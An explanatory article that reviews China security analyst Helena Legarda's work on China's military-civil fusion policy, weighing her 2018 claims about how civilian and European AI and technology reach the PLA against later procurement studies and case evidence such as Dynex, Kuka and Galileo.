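# Helena Legarda on China's military-civil fusion, artificial intelligence and Europe

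## Who is Helena Legarda, and what is military-civil fusion?

Helena Legarda is a China security analyst who heads the foreign relations programme at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a research institute in Berlin. Part of her work is on military-civil fusion, China's national policy of joining its civilian and military economies, research and technology so that each serves the other. Artificial intelligence (AI) falls within that policy because companies and universities develop most of it for civilian use, while armed forces want it for drones, surveillance and command. Legarda writes mainly for European governments. She is concerned that Chinese firms and institutes that buy or co-develop European technology may also supply the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party.

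### Career and publications

The Delphi Forum, a conference in Greece, gave Legarda's title as Head of Program, Foreign Relations, when it listed her as a speaker in April 2026. MERICS's *China is "securitizing" its economy* gives the same title. An older profile at China Observers describes her as a research coordinator who led the institute's China Security Project. Before joining MERICS, she worked at the European Union's delegation to China and at China Policy, a research and advisory firm in Beijing. Her MERICS biography also lists a master's degree in public policy from Harvard, a bachelor's degree in Chinese studies from Oxford, and language study at Peking University.

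Her fullest text on fusion is *Emerging technology dominance* (Nouwens and Legarda, December 2018). It surveys six fields (space, cyber, quantum technology, AI, automated systems and robotics), describes cases in which European know-how had reached China, and proposes remedies. Meia Nouwens worked at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a defence think tank in London, which published the report with MERICS. The section on AI runs to about a page, most of it on state plans, investment and China's supply of data, with a single paragraph on military uses. Anyone who wants Legarda's view of military AI has to piece it together largely from that page and the neighbouring ones on drones and robots.

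Her later publications deal less with the subject. In *China's arms industry is increasingly global*, Legarda and Gunter (2024) studied what China's state-owned arms makers sell abroad. Legarda wrote on Beijing's sales strategy and her colleague Jacob Gunter on the manufacturer Norinco, and they hardly discussed civilian technology. In *China Security and Risk Tracker 01/2025*, Legarda and Katja Drinhausen (2025) examined China's first white paper on national security. They found that the leadership had added four types of security to its official list since 2022, including AI security and data security. AI appears there as something for the party to protect and control rather than as a source of supply for the armed forces.

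Legarda (2025) mentions fusion again in *The Arctic, outer space and influence-building*, a report she wrote alone that October. She calls fusion "one of the vehicles" through which the Chinese government draws companies into its push into outer space, the polar regions, cyberspace and the deep sea. Chinese officials group these four domains as "strategic new frontiers". The report mentions in passing that in 2023 the foreign ministry suggested adding AI to the group.

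Much of her other work deals with regional security. MERICS's *Indo-Pacific* lists a July 2024 study of tensions in the South China Sea, which she wrote with five co-authors, and a September 2024 comment on the German navy in the Taiwan Strait. She and Grzegorz Stec also wrote an audit of how well 11 European countries can withstand China-related risks. First published in October 2024, the audit returns to the policy questions of the 2018 report.

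### Dual-use technology

Fusion depends on the fact that much technology is dual-use, meaning it can serve both civilian and military purposes. Nouwens and Legarda take their definition from the EU's 2009 regulation on exports, which covers goods, software and technical knowledge. An item counts as dual-use because of what it can do, regardless of who made it or why. BeiDou, China's counterpart to GPS, guides civilian traffic and also provides the PLA with timing and missile targeting, as Legarda notes in her 2025 report. An item's purpose is not always clear from its hardware. In June 2016 China launched Aolong-1, a spacecraft with a robotic arm for clearing debris from orbit. Nouwens and Legarda report a suspicion that such an arm could also disable another country's satellite.

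For decades, new technology tended to start in military laboratories and pass into civilian life. Baldwin (2024), in *Critical Dual-Use Technologies*, a report for the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, describes how armed forces now increasingly depend on products that companies first developed for commercial markets. This shift affects every modern military, including the American one, and is a large part of why Chinese planners care so much about their civilian technology sector.

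In China, support passes both ways between the civilian and military sectors. In 2017 the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group launched what was then the world's largest swarm of fixed-wing drones, using commercial aircraft from a private company, Skywalker Technology. In the other direction, a 2020 textbook from China's National Defense University, which Legarda quotes, urges the armed forces to support polar research. The military also benefits from this research, because Chinese Arctic expeditions have surveyed the ocean and modelled how sound travels through it, which submarine crews need to know.

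### How fusion became a national strategy

The Chinese term is 军民融合 (*junmin ronghe*). Nouwens and Legarda mostly write "civil-military integration" for the same policy; "military-civil fusion" has since become the usual English name.

China was trying to align military and civilian interests before Xi Jinping became its leader in 2012. *Can the 15th Five-Year Plan Fix the People's Liberation Army's Procurement Bottlenecks?* (Liao and Arostegui, 2026) traces these attempts back to Deng Xiaoping, who led the country from the late 1970s. According to *Beyond Fusion* (Tobin, Goldman and Kurata, 2024), Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, urged "Military-Civil Fusion with Chinese characteristics" in 2007, but few people in the United States paid attention.

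Xi made military-civil fusion a national strategy. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2026), a feature in *The Diplomat*, dates the change to 2015, citing a speech on 12 March in which Xi called for the country to "deeply implement" the strategy. That year's defence white paper had a subsection on fusion. The outline of the 13th Five-Year Plan, the government's programme for 2016–2020, also had one, and singled out the sea, space and cyberspace for major projects. The outline was published in March 2016, but Nouwens and Legarda misdate the plan to the party congress of 2012.

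In 2017 the party created a central commission to run the strategy, with Xi as its first director. Nouwens and Legarda call it the Central Commission for Integrated Military and Civilian Development, while other writers call it the Central Military-Civil Fusion Development Commission. The provinces set up their own commissions, with offices for the daily work. In December 2017, in an early project under the central commission's authority, the cyber security company 360 Enterprise Security Group opened a centre in Mianyang, Sichuan province, to build cyber defences for military use.

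The year before, the leadership had broken up the General Armaments Department, which handled military research, development and procurement, and divided its functions among new bodies. It also placed the military's Science and Technology Commission directly under the Central Military Commission, the PLA's highest command body. According to Liao and Arostegui, the PLA then opened online procurement platforms and published equipment catalogues so that civilian firms could see what it wanted, and new pricing rules standardised how it would pay them. By 2022 the government had more than 30 industrial demonstration bases that offered tax incentives and subsidies to companies willing to enter the defence supply chain.

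Kania (2023), in testimony to a US congressional commission, explains the strategy as a way around long-standing problems in Chinese military research and acquisition, which state-owned enterprises had traditionally dominated. The strategy also reflects the leadership's ambition to have "basically" achieved full military modernisation by 2035 and to have a "world-class" military by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. Neither goal has a public measure, so progress is hard to judge from outside. Nouwens and Legarda argue that Chinese leaders hope new technology will let them "leapfrog" the United States, gaining an advantage in areas such as AI and quantum technology that conventional forces alone would not give them.

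### How it differs from defence contracting

In ordinary defence contracting, a ministry decides what it needs, invites offers and pays a company to deliver. The company can decline. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to interpret video and images, after employees and the public objected. Nouwens and Legarda contrast this with China's major technology companies, which they say quickly embraced the government's strategy.

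Fusion includes ordinary contracts, but the party gets involved much earlier, when it chooses priority sectors, directs money to them and sets their targets. Nouwens and Legarda report that more than 35 Chinese technology companies have party committees inside them to keep corporate aims in line with the party's. The strategy also goes beyond procurement. Kania writes that its means include data, capital and personnel, and that it extends to emergency response and mobilisation for war. Lee (2025), in *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy*, calls it a whole-of-society approach that includes universities as well as industry. Kunce and Kania (2026), in *Organizing Power*, regard the American and Chinese arrangements as fundamentally different models, with different consequences for legitimacy and for each country's capacity to mobilise.

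It is hard to establish how far the Chinese state compels anyone to take part, and the public evidence is thinner than speeches by US officials suggest. Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, said in January 2020 that Chinese companies and researchers must share technology with the military "under penalty of law". Vice President Mike Pence had said much the same three months earlier, and had included foreign companies in China. A draft law on fusion has circulated since 2018, but the government had not published it by January 2026, according to Liao and Arostegui. Nouwens and Legarda cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges organisations and citizens to assist national intelligence work. That duty is broad, and worrying for anybody who shares data with a Chinese partner, but it is not a general order to hand technology to the army. A firm in a one-party state may still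 find it unwise to refuse an official request, even if no law requires it to comply.

Many companies remain outside the system. By 2019 only about 2,000 civilian firms had approval as defence suppliers, a tiny share of China's industrial base. The number has grown since, but Liao and Arostegui write that complex licensing, strict secrecy rules and weak protection of intellectual property are still obstacles. Ten state-owned conglomerates still dominate the defence industry, and their executives hold vice-ministerial rank, which gives them influence over the officials who buy from them. Some supposedly private suppliers are subsidiaries of these conglomerates. Nouwens and Legarda wrote in 2018 that bringing state giants and private firms together "remains a challenge". The strategy's existence is therefore poor evidence that any particular Chinese company works for the PLA.

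### Does the strategy still exist?

Chinese leaders have largely stopped using the term in public. Xi seems to have last used it publicly in 2019, and that year's government work report was the last to include it. The five-year plan outlines of March 2021 and 13 March 2026 both left it out. Provincial governments followed. Shandong devoted a whole section of one plan to fusion, but in the next the term appeared only in the name of a demonstration zone in the city of Qingdao.

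*The Diplomat*'s feature attributes the silence to American pressure. In 2020 the first Trump administration barred Chinese students and researchers with links to fusion entities and restricted investment in companies that support the PLA, which made open association with the policy risky. The evidence that the work continued varies in strength. The party's charter, as revised in 2022, still names fusion among the seven strategies the party pledges to carry out. An appendix to Guangdong province's plan of January 2021 mentions a forthcoming plan for the "deep development" of fusion, which the province never released. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* infers from this that a secret national plan almost certainly exists, which is plausible, though no outsider has produced one. In Qingdao, a laboratory that a civilian marine institute shares with the navy's submarine academy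 dropped "fusion" from its name but kept working on undersea warfare.

The provincial commissions are better documented than the central one. Shandong's was operating in 2025, and the Fujian government's website still lists its commission's office. The latest reference to the central commission's office in the same feature dates from 2022. This shows that the central commission still existed after the term disappeared from the 2021 plan, but not how active it is now.

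Chinese documents also use a newer name for this aim, "integrated national strategic system and capabilities", or "national strategic integration" for short. *China Pursues 'National Strategic Integration' for its Centenary Goals*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, calls this the successor to fusion and describes it as a system that connects China's main plans for science, industry and defence. Liao and Arostegui instead treat fusion as one part of the larger scheme. In both readings, the effort to connect civilian technology with military power continues.

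This helps explain an apparent contradiction about the newest five-year plan. The Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief Volume 25 Issue 21* reads the party's October 2025 recommendations for the plan as a stronger commitment to fusion, whereas *The Diplomat*'s feature finds no mention of fusion in the outline that the government issued five months later. Both can be right, because they discuss different documents and the Jamestown reading concerns the substance of the reforms rather than the wording.

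People outside China still use the old name. Legarda used it in October 2025 to describe a policy in operation. When the Pentagon updated its list of Chinese military companies on 8 June 2026, FDD's *Military-civil fusion*, a page from a Washington think tank, described the listed firms as supporting the fusion programme. But researchers can no longer follow the policy by searching Chinese plans for the term, so some have turned to purchasing records. For CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), researchers at Georgetown University collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded and made public in 2023 and 2024.

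## How does she say civilian AI reaches the Chinese military, and does later evidence agree?

In their 2018 report, Nouwens and Legarda describe a chain from party planners, through companies that the state subsidises and protects, to a military customer. Contract records from 2023 and 2024 support their main point that civilian organisations supply the military, showing that many civilian companies and universities now sell AI to the PLA. But state-owned arms groups still win the largest contracts, and later evidence gives little support to the claim that Chinese technology companies joined in quickly.

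### From party plan to military supplier

The process begins when the party draws up plans for chosen industries. National and local governments then set targets for productivity and Chinese companies' market share. Under Made in China 2025, a state programme to upgrade ten industries, officials wanted Chinese industrial robots to make up half the domestic market by 2020 and 70% by 2025.

Nouwens and Legarda cite an estimate by the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that since 2014 Beijing had announced 1.7 trillion renminbi (about $250 billion) to develop strategic industries and acquire foreign technology. At least 21 cities and five provinces had pledged another $6 billion in subsidies for robotics. Public buyers also favour Chinese suppliers, and security rules bar foreign firms from fields such as cloud computing and autonomous systems unless they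 form a joint venture. This protection helps a few companies grow into "national champions". The report's examples are the internet companies Baidu and Tencent, which get favourable terms from state banks and investment funds.

The steps described so far are ordinary industrial policy. They are connected to the armed forces through party committees inside technology companies and through agreements that military branches have signed with universities and software developers. The report's example is the Strategic Support Force, which ran the PLA's space and cyber operations. (The PLA dissolved it in 2024, according to *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) for the American research organisation RAND.) In 2017 the force's deputy commander, Li Shangfu, moved to the department that manages equipment for the whole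 military. Some analysts took the move as a sign that emerging technology was entering mainstream procurement.

The 2017 swarm that China Electronics Technology Group (CETC) flew with Skywalker's commercial drones illustrates the last step. It was a demonstration, and Nouwens and Legarda give no evidence that the PLA later bought the system. They also mention a more ambitious private product, a supersonic cruise missile that the explosives company Guangdong Hongda Blasting exhibited in 2018. Skywalker's role appears more typical, since Dupont-Sinhsattanak (2025) found in *Modernizing a giant* that private companies mainly supply the big state conglomerates, which still receive larger subsidies and are still the only companies able to assemble advanced weapon systems.

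Investment funds and party committees are weaker channels than the report suggests. *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, counted more than 35 investment funds for fusion set up since 2015, with expected capital of over $68.5 billion. It also found signs that some funds did not spend all they raised or claimed to hold more than they did, and it was unclear how much of the money went back to state-owned arms makers. Party committees do not guarantee obedience either. The paper cites research on Chinese corporate governance which found that even state-owned enterprises often followed party orders only symbolically. The number of committees is therefore a poor measure of how much technology is transferred.

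The planning has become more centralised since 2018. IGCC (2025), a report from a University of California research institute, describes how the party created a Central Science and Technology Commission in 2023 to tighten its control over research.

### What the report expected from AI

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published the Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. In December the industry ministry issued a three-year action plan that was almost entirely civilian. It covered products such as connected cars and medical imaging systems, the chips and sensors they need, AI in factories, and shared resources such as training data. The science ministry also chose an "AI national team" of companies and gave each a field to lead. Baidu got autonomous driving, and iFlytek, a speech recognition company, got voice technology.

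Nouwens and Legarda judged China "well-placed" to reach its AI goals because Chinese companies had attracted 48% of the world's funding for AI start-ups in 2017 and had access to an enormous amount of data. To illustrate the data advantage, they compared 1.4 billion mobile phone users in China with 427 million in the United States. The American figure exceeds the country's population, so it presumably counts subscriptions. The number of phones is also only a rough guide to how much useful data a company holds, and a worse guide to how much an army holds.

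They expected the PLA to use AI in armed drones and drone swarms, in missiles that need no guidance after launch, in cyberattacks and in early warning. They also linked AI to "system-of-systems" warfare, in which a force tries to paralyse the networks that join an enemy's sensors, commanders and weapons. Two Chinese writers they quoted predicted that "brain supremacy", the ability to disrupt an enemy's thinking, would replace the older aim of dominating land, sea and air. The passage is a fair summary of what people expected in 2018, but it is weak evidence of actual programmes because its sources, apart from a RAND study of systems warfare, are news articles.

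The neighbouring pages on vehicles and robots give more concrete examples of how civilian products could become military ones. Driver-assistance software for cars is a first step towards self-driving supply trucks. Chinese companies made 70% of the world's commercial drones, and the PLA was already using military drones for reconnaissance. Nouwens and Legarda add that the PLA saw unmanned systems as a temporary way to compensate for its personnel's poor combat readiness.

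They were cautious about timing. They wrote that the PLA had not yet used drones directly in combat and that some of the technologies in the report might not enter military service for years because they were too expensive or too immature, or had no clear use. Later evidence supports this caution, and their doubts about bringing private companies and large state-owned ones together, better than it supports the report's broad statements about Chinese companies' enthusiasm.

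### Did Chinese companies embrace fusion quickly?

Nouwens and Legarda contrast Google's withdrawal from Project Maven with China, where they say "all major industries and technology companies" quickly embraced fusion. They cite a source for Google's decision but none for the claim about China.

The figures CNAS collected suggest otherwise. Chinese experts estimated that only 2% of the country's private high-tech companies did defence work in 2019, mostly in auxiliary roles, up from less than 1% in 2010. In 2016 about 1,000 private companies held the licence to develop or produce advanced weapons, though not every military supplier needs one.

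Companies had good reasons to avoid military work. Commercial work often paid better, and licensing was slow. Firms with foreign investors, including investors from Hong Kong and Macau, could not get licences at all, which was an obstacle for many of the largest technology companies. The security company Qihoo 360 gave up its American stock listing and relisted in China, apparently to prove its loyalty. Big companies have also stalled when civilian authorities demanded data. When the internet regulator asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, Didi handed it over on paper, which made it harder to use. Tencent and the e-commerce company Alibaba at first refused to give the central bank data for a credit-scoring scheme. Large companies therefore do not comply automatically, although a request from the military might carry more weight.

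Several well-known companies did take part. The Diplomat's *At the Nexus of Military-Civil Fusion and Technological Innovation in China* (2021) describes how Hikvision, which makes surveillance cameras, supplied the PLA and openly discussed its fusion work at an aerospace forum. Alibaba worked on dual-use technology with Norinco, a state arms maker. Baidu ran a joint laboratory with CETC that reportedly studied AI for military command. So the 2018 report's statement is true of some prominent companies but wrong about the industry as a whole.

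The American side of the contrast has also weakened. After leaving Maven, Google kept seeking other Pentagon work, while Amazon and Microsoft competed fiercely for a large military cloud computing contract. Google has since loosened its own limits on military AI. Wang and colleagues report that an official PLA social media account responded by warning the United States against "opening Pandora's box".

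Google could refuse to take any further part in the work, but in China, CNAS concludes, the authorities can force a company to hand over a particular technology if they want it badly enough. They rely mainly on incentives, though, because coercion is a poor way to get thousands of suppliers to cooperate on complex equipment.

### Who wins the PLA's AI contracts

By 2025 researchers could check her account against purchasing records. CSET used keyword searches and language models to identify 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. "AI-related" is a broad label that covers drones, simulators, data processing and robotics as well as language models. Altogether, 3,789 organisations bid, and 1,560 won at least one contract.

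The researchers then looked closely at the 338 organisations that won two or more, sorting them into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not describe themselves as state-owned.

| Type of winner | Number | Disclosed contract value | Average disclosed contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
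| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Nontraditional vendors made up 72% of the repeat winners and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. Two-thirds of these vendors had opened after 2010. But state-owned enterprises received about 63% of the money, and CETC, the company behind the 2017 swarm, won 90 contracts, the most of any state-owned enterprise. These figures support both parts of the 2018 account, that new companies have entered the market and that the old conglomerates still dominate its more valuable part.

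iFlytek Digital came close to following the path that Nouwens and Legarda described. Its former parent, iFlytek, was the national team's choice for voice technology. iFlytek Digital won 20 contracts, including one for a speech processing and translation system and another for a decision-support system. The parent sold its shares in 2021, but iFlytek executives were among the new owners. No other nontraditional vendor won as many contracts, so Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent each won fewer than 20 in these public notices, if any.

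Another company, Sichuan Tengden, shows that expertise can move from the state arms industry to a formally private company and back to the military. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded it in 2016, and two provincial-level governments invested heavily. Tengden later sold the TB-001 combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it on surveillance missions around Japan and Taiwan. CSET calls this one of the first known cases in which a company outside the state sector supplied the PLA with a complete military system.

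Most of the 55 research institutions were civilian universities, but the Chinese Academy of Sciences and seven universities with long-standing defence ties won almost half of this group's contracts. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 contracts. Tsinghua University won seven, one of them for software that generates virtual targets for drones. East China Normal University, which an Australian database of Chinese universities' defence links rated "low risk", won five, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings.

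These numbers leave out classified contracts, which the PLA does not publish. The awards with a disclosed value totaled only $535.5 million over two years, a tiny part of Chinese military spending. A company that does not report state ownership may still have ties to the state, and CSET thinks many do. The researchers also could not tell whether the fusion strategy had brought in the new suppliers. China's technology industry grew rapidly over the same years, and some of these companies might have sought military customers anyway.

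### What the PLA wants, and what it lacks

Contract awards show who sells to the PLA. To study what it tries to buy, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the same two years for *China's Military AI Wish List*. They translated the requests with a language model and read a large subset themselves. They describe themes rather than count requests by type because many documents were vague or covered several uses. The originals are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually, so outsiders cannot easily check their interpretation.

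Several uses match the 2018 list, including drone swarms, cyber operations and better sensors. In one request, the PLA asked for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. But decision support, which Nouwens and Legarda do not name, is much more prominent in the requests. The PLA wants software that combines reports from many sources, locates targets and forecasts political events from news and social media. Probasco and colleagues link this interest to the PLA's lack of trust in its officers' judgement. The PLA now appears to hope that machines will make up for poorly prepared commanders, as it hoped in 2018 that they would for troops.

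Most requests had small budgets, and many set deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for trials and prototypes. None was for a major weapons system. Many required bidders to have operated for at least three years, which excludes the newest companies even though the process is supposed to attract outsiders. The requests don't show whether anyone delivered a working product or whether the PLA adopted it.

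Chinese military researchers are frank about the difficulties. Wang and colleagues read more than 100 articles published in 16 PLA-affiliated journals between January 2024 and July 2025. The articles deal mostly with logistics and with faster "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. The military researchers also complain of a shortage of real-world data. Underwater sensors are limited, there are few datasets of the environment, and records of complex air combat are scarce. The researchers propose collecting more data, generating artificial data and designing algorithms that need less of it.

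This weakens the data argument in the 2018 report. Data from a billion phones may help a company improve a voice assistant or a face recognition system, and it could help the security services follow people, but it does little to train a computer to recognise a submarine. The PLA authors also worry that officers do not understand AI well enough, that enemies will deceive it with false signals and that commanders will overlook whatever the software leaves out. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that journal articles may differ from what units do in practice. Still, PLA authors have little reason to invent weaknesses in their own forces, so their complaints deserve some weight.

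### Did China overtake the West by 2025?

Nouwens and Legarda write that China aimed to overtake the West in AI by 2025 and to be a global leader by 2030, with AI and related industries worth 11 trillion renminbi ($1.6 trillion). They cite an ABC News article from October 2018 rather than the State Council's plan, so the wording of the 2025 goal may be a journalist's.

China missed the goal as written. In February 2026, Probasco and colleagues described China as a leader in facial recognition and competitive in language models, but still behind the United States in the most advanced ones. This was still true in December 2026, when the strongest public models came from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best Chinese models were some months behind, although they led among models that anyone can download and run. The 2030 goal is looser, and China arguably meets it already.

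A gap of some months may matter less to an army than to a technology company. Probasco and colleagues warn that better American models will not ensure that the American military adopts AI faster than the PLA. Hardware could be a tighter constraint, since the PLA's requests include advanced chips made by the American companies Nvidia and AMD. In some requests, the PLA also asks contractors to deploy models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models for anyone to download. Contractors can use these models without a joint laboratory, a fusion fund or any agreement with DeepSeek, a route that the 2018 report does not describe.

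## How does European research and technology reach China's military, and how strong are her examples?

Some of the technology that Chinese suppliers sell to the PLA came from abroad. Nouwens and Legarda describe how it leaves Europe, using several well-known cases. Most of these cases involve a real transfer of European technology or knowledge to China, but only the ship engines clearly ended up in military equipment. The others depend on unnamed sources and press reports, or on fears about what might happen later. None of the cases is mainly about AI, so the evidence on AI has to come from other researchers.

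### The routes

Nouwens and Legarda list company purchases, cyber espionage, joint research, recruitment of scientists, exports and joint ventures as routes. These routes pass on different things. A company that imports an engine or a chip gets a product it can use but may not be able to make. If it buys the manufacturer, it also gets the patents, the designs and the staff who know how to run the production line. Partners in joint research learn each other's methods while still developing them, often long before they publish. Recruitment brings experts to China, and Nouwens and Legarda name two state programmes that recruit from the world's top universities, the Thousand Talents Plan and the 111 Project.

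The report's main European example of espionage is the German company Siemens. In November 2017 American prosecutors charged three Chinese nationals with hacking Siemens and two other firms. The three had ties to a security company that was reportedly affiliated with a PLA hacking unit, and Nouwens and Legarda mention a rumour that the hackers wanted Siemens's research on guidance and navigation. The charges don't prove that the three did the hacking, and the rumour is even weaker evidence of their motive. Nouwens and Legarda also cite an estimate that cyber espionage would cost Europe up to €60 billion in economic growth in 2018, but that figure covers espionage by every country, not just China.

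In a joint venture, a foreign company typically shares technology with a Chinese partner in return for access to the Chinese market. Nouwens and Legarda add that China's 2017 Cybersecurity Law makes foreign companies store their data on Chinese servers and submit to government inspections, which could expose trade secrets. They give no example of a European joint venture whose technology reached the PLA.

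### Ship engines

The engines are the strongest case, because an engine inside a warship is in military use whatever its maker intended. The PLA Navy's Jiangkai I and II frigates run on diesels from S.E.M.T. Pielstick, a French subsidiary of the German manufacturer MAN Diesel & Turbo. Chinese factories also build civilian marine diesels under licence from another German company, MTU Friedrichshafen, and the navy reportedly uses them in its Song-class attack submarines. Nouwens and Legarda rely on news reports here, as in most of their cases, but they present the frigate engines as fact and hedge only on the submarines.

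Marine diesels are an old technology, however, and Nouwens and Legarda do not allege that the sales were illegal. They use the case to show how much EU export rules leave to national governments. They mistakenly write that the EU's 1998 code of conduct on arms exports predates the Maastricht Treaty, which came into force in 1993. They seem to have confused the code with the arms embargo that European leaders declared against China in 1989. The error does not undermine their main point, because the embargo is a political declaration that does not legally bind member states.

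The only guilty plea they report in this part of their argument came from a Canadian company, Pratt & Whitney Canada, which admitted in an American court in 2012 that it had broken US export law. Prosecutors said it had sent China modified software for testing a new military helicopter, whose engines the company had exported legally.

### Dynex Semiconductor

In 2008 Zhuzhou CSR Times Electric, part of a state-owned Chinese train manufacturer, bought 75% of the British chipmaker Dynex Semiconductor through Dynex's Canadian parent company. Dynex made insulated-gate bipolar transistors, switches that control large electric currents in trains, electric cars and power grids. Nouwens and Legarda write that Dynex's chips were "reportedly fundamental" to the electromagnetic catapult that launches aircraft from China's new carrier.

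The transfer of know-how is well documented. *Open Arms* (Angliviel de la Beaumelle, Spevack and Thorne, 2019), a report for the American research organisation C4ADS, reconstructs it from company statements and Chinese media. The new owner kept Dynex's staff and by 2013 had enlarged its research team from 12 people to 40, including researchers from China. From 2012 Dynex's managers helped build a similar factory in Zhuzhou, in Hunan province, and taught the team there how to make the chips. The two companies shared the intellectual property in the new technology. Britain added this type of transistor to its list of controlled dual-use goods within a year of the purchase, but the know-how still left the country.

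The evidence of military use is much thinner. It comes from news reports in 2017 and 2018 that quoted unnamed military and company sources. One, in the South China Morning Post, linked China's confidence in the catapult to its new ability to make the chips itself. Angliviel de la Beaumelle and colleagues add some circumstantial evidence. Around 2013 other companies in the same group began to obtain licences for military production, and in 2015 local media reported that Times Electric's parent institute had entered the naval market. They accept that the purchase may have been genuinely civilian at the time.

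China has since put the catapult into service on the carrier *Fujian*, which joined the navy in November 2025. The Star's *Meet Ma Weiming, the Chinese naval genius behind the Fujian’s catapult* (2025) credits the breakthrough to Ma, a Chinese admiral. According to Defense One (2024), he and a colleague at his naval laboratory had worked on related problems for about 20 years, so they started before the Dynex purchase. British know-how may well have helped China make an important component sooner, but the navy had its own experts in the field, so "fundamental" is probably too strong.

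### Galileo and the quantum satellite

China joined Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation project, in 2003 and contributed €200 million. The EU barred it from taking part in 2007. Nouwens and Legarda write that by then China had seen information with military uses and had reportedly built some of it into BeiDou, its own navigation system. China's membership in Galileo and the PLA's use of BeiDou are both on record, but their source for the claim that Galileo information went into BeiDou is a Reuters investigation of December 2013. They do not say which component or design China copied. China launched its first BeiDou satellites in 2000, so Galileo could have improved the system but did not start it.

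The quantum satellite is her weakest example. In quantum communication, two users share an encryption key by sending particles of light. Anyone who intercepts the particles disturbs them, which the users can detect. The Austrian physicist Anton Zeilinger proposed a satellite for such experiments to the European Space Agency, which took too long to decide. He then turned to a Chinese team under Pan Jianwei, whose doctorate he had supervised, and China launched the satellite in August 2016.

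Nouwens and Legarda call this "a clear case" of cooperation that produced a system the PLA then used. But earlier in the same report, they write that the use of quantum technology in military operations "has not yet materialised". Their source for the collaboration is a *Nature* article from December 2012, almost four years before the launch, so it cannot show what the PLA did with the satellite. Armed forces would certainly like communications that nobody can secretly intercept, so future military use is a reason for concern. The case is better evidence for another of their complaints, that European institutions are slow to fund their own scientists.

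### Kuka

Kuka, based in Augsburg, is one of the world's leading makers of industrial robots. The Chinese appliance manufacturer Midea took it over in 2016 in a deal worth €4.5 billion, according to DW's *CEO exit raises questions at Kuka* (2018). Midea had said it did not want the whole company, but China Observers reports that Kuka officially came under full Chinese ownership in May 2022.

Midea therefore controls all of Kuka's technology and expertise. Nouwens and Legarda do not identify any Kuka robot, patent or engineer that went to the PLA. The specific worry they report is commercial. Kuka's partners in the German car industry were uneasy about keeping research centres in China because of its cyber security laws and the state's growing influence over foreign companies. American regulators did see a risk in Kuka's US aerospace operation, and Kuka sold it before the takeover to satisfy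 them (Fortune, 2016). The sale probably removed some of the work that would have most interested a military buyer.

Ten years after Midea's bid, Vogler (2026), in *Wie sich Kuka seit der Übernahme aus China verändert hat*, wrote that the fears had not come true so far. Kuka's turnover rose from €3.5 billion in 2017 to €4.1 billion in 2023, according to Kaulfuhs-Berger (2025), in *Germany and China*. Johannes Fottner, an engineering professor in Munich whom he interviewed, also pointed out that no German investor had made a suitable bid. Midea evidently did not buy Kuka to strip it and close it down. But Kuka's sales are weak evidence about which designs Midea's engineers in China have seen, so it remains unclear whether technology was transferred.

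### What other researchers found about AI

MERICS's *AI entanglements* (Arcesati, Chang et al., 2023), written by four of Legarda's colleagues, has the largest count of joint AI research. It found 36,951 English-language AI papers from 2017 to 2022 with at least one author at an institution in China and one in the EU, Britain, Norway or Switzerland. About 47% of them had British partners. The count uses OpenAlex, an open database of academic papers, and leaves out papers with more than 20 authors.

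Of these papers, 16,386 (44%) had at least one author at a Chinese institution that the military controls or has close ties with. These institutions include the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), the PLA's top university, and nominally civilian universities that do a lot of defence research. A medical imaging paper written with one of those civilian universities counts as much as a paper on missiles. OpenAlex often credits work to a whole university rather than a particular laboratory, which makes it harder to separate civilian departments from military ones. But the researchers left out Tsinghua University, although it does important military AI research. The total could therefore overstate or understate the amount of risky work.

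Some individual papers are more worrying than the total. In 2017 researchers at Cranfield University in Britain and the Beijing Institute of Technology published a joint paper on missile guidance. In 2022 a researcher at the German armed forces' university in Munich worked with colleagues at the PLA Information Engineering University on software that finds buildings in aerial and satellite images, the sort of ability that automated targeting systems need.

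In the same year, a group of European newsrooms led by the Dutch outlet Follow the Money and the German outlet CORRECTIV published its own count, which covered all fields of science. The journalists examined 350,000 publications and found 2,994 that European universities had produced with Chinese military universities since 2000. NL Times' *European universities partnered with Chinese military on 3,000 studies in two decades* reports that 2,210 of these papers involved NUDT, and that British universities took part in 1,389, German ones in 349 and Dutch ones in 288. The total is far below the MERICS figure, despite the longer period, mainly because the journalists concentrated on universities run by the military. This makes it the better guide to direct contact with the PLA, though it may overstate the number of projects, since one project can produce several papers.

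DW's *Are European academics helping China's military?* (2022) also describes a NUDT graduate who earned a doctorate in computer science in Germany and then returned to a job at NUDT. His German supervisor had never given the military connection much thought. His case is stronger evidence of transfer than a list of papers, because the PLA gained a trained researcher. When the journalists asked German universities about particular papers, two replied that the work was basic research, which export controls do not cover.

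Interviews by the MERICS researchers suggest that this answer is not always true. An export control officer at a European university told them that its scientists routinely did "clearly dual-use" AI research with military-linked partners in China, and that most of this work was not basic research. A national authority had recently ordered the university to stop a project with a Chinese defence university. In another case, the speech recognition company iFlytek approached a European researcher, who declined after receiving security advice.

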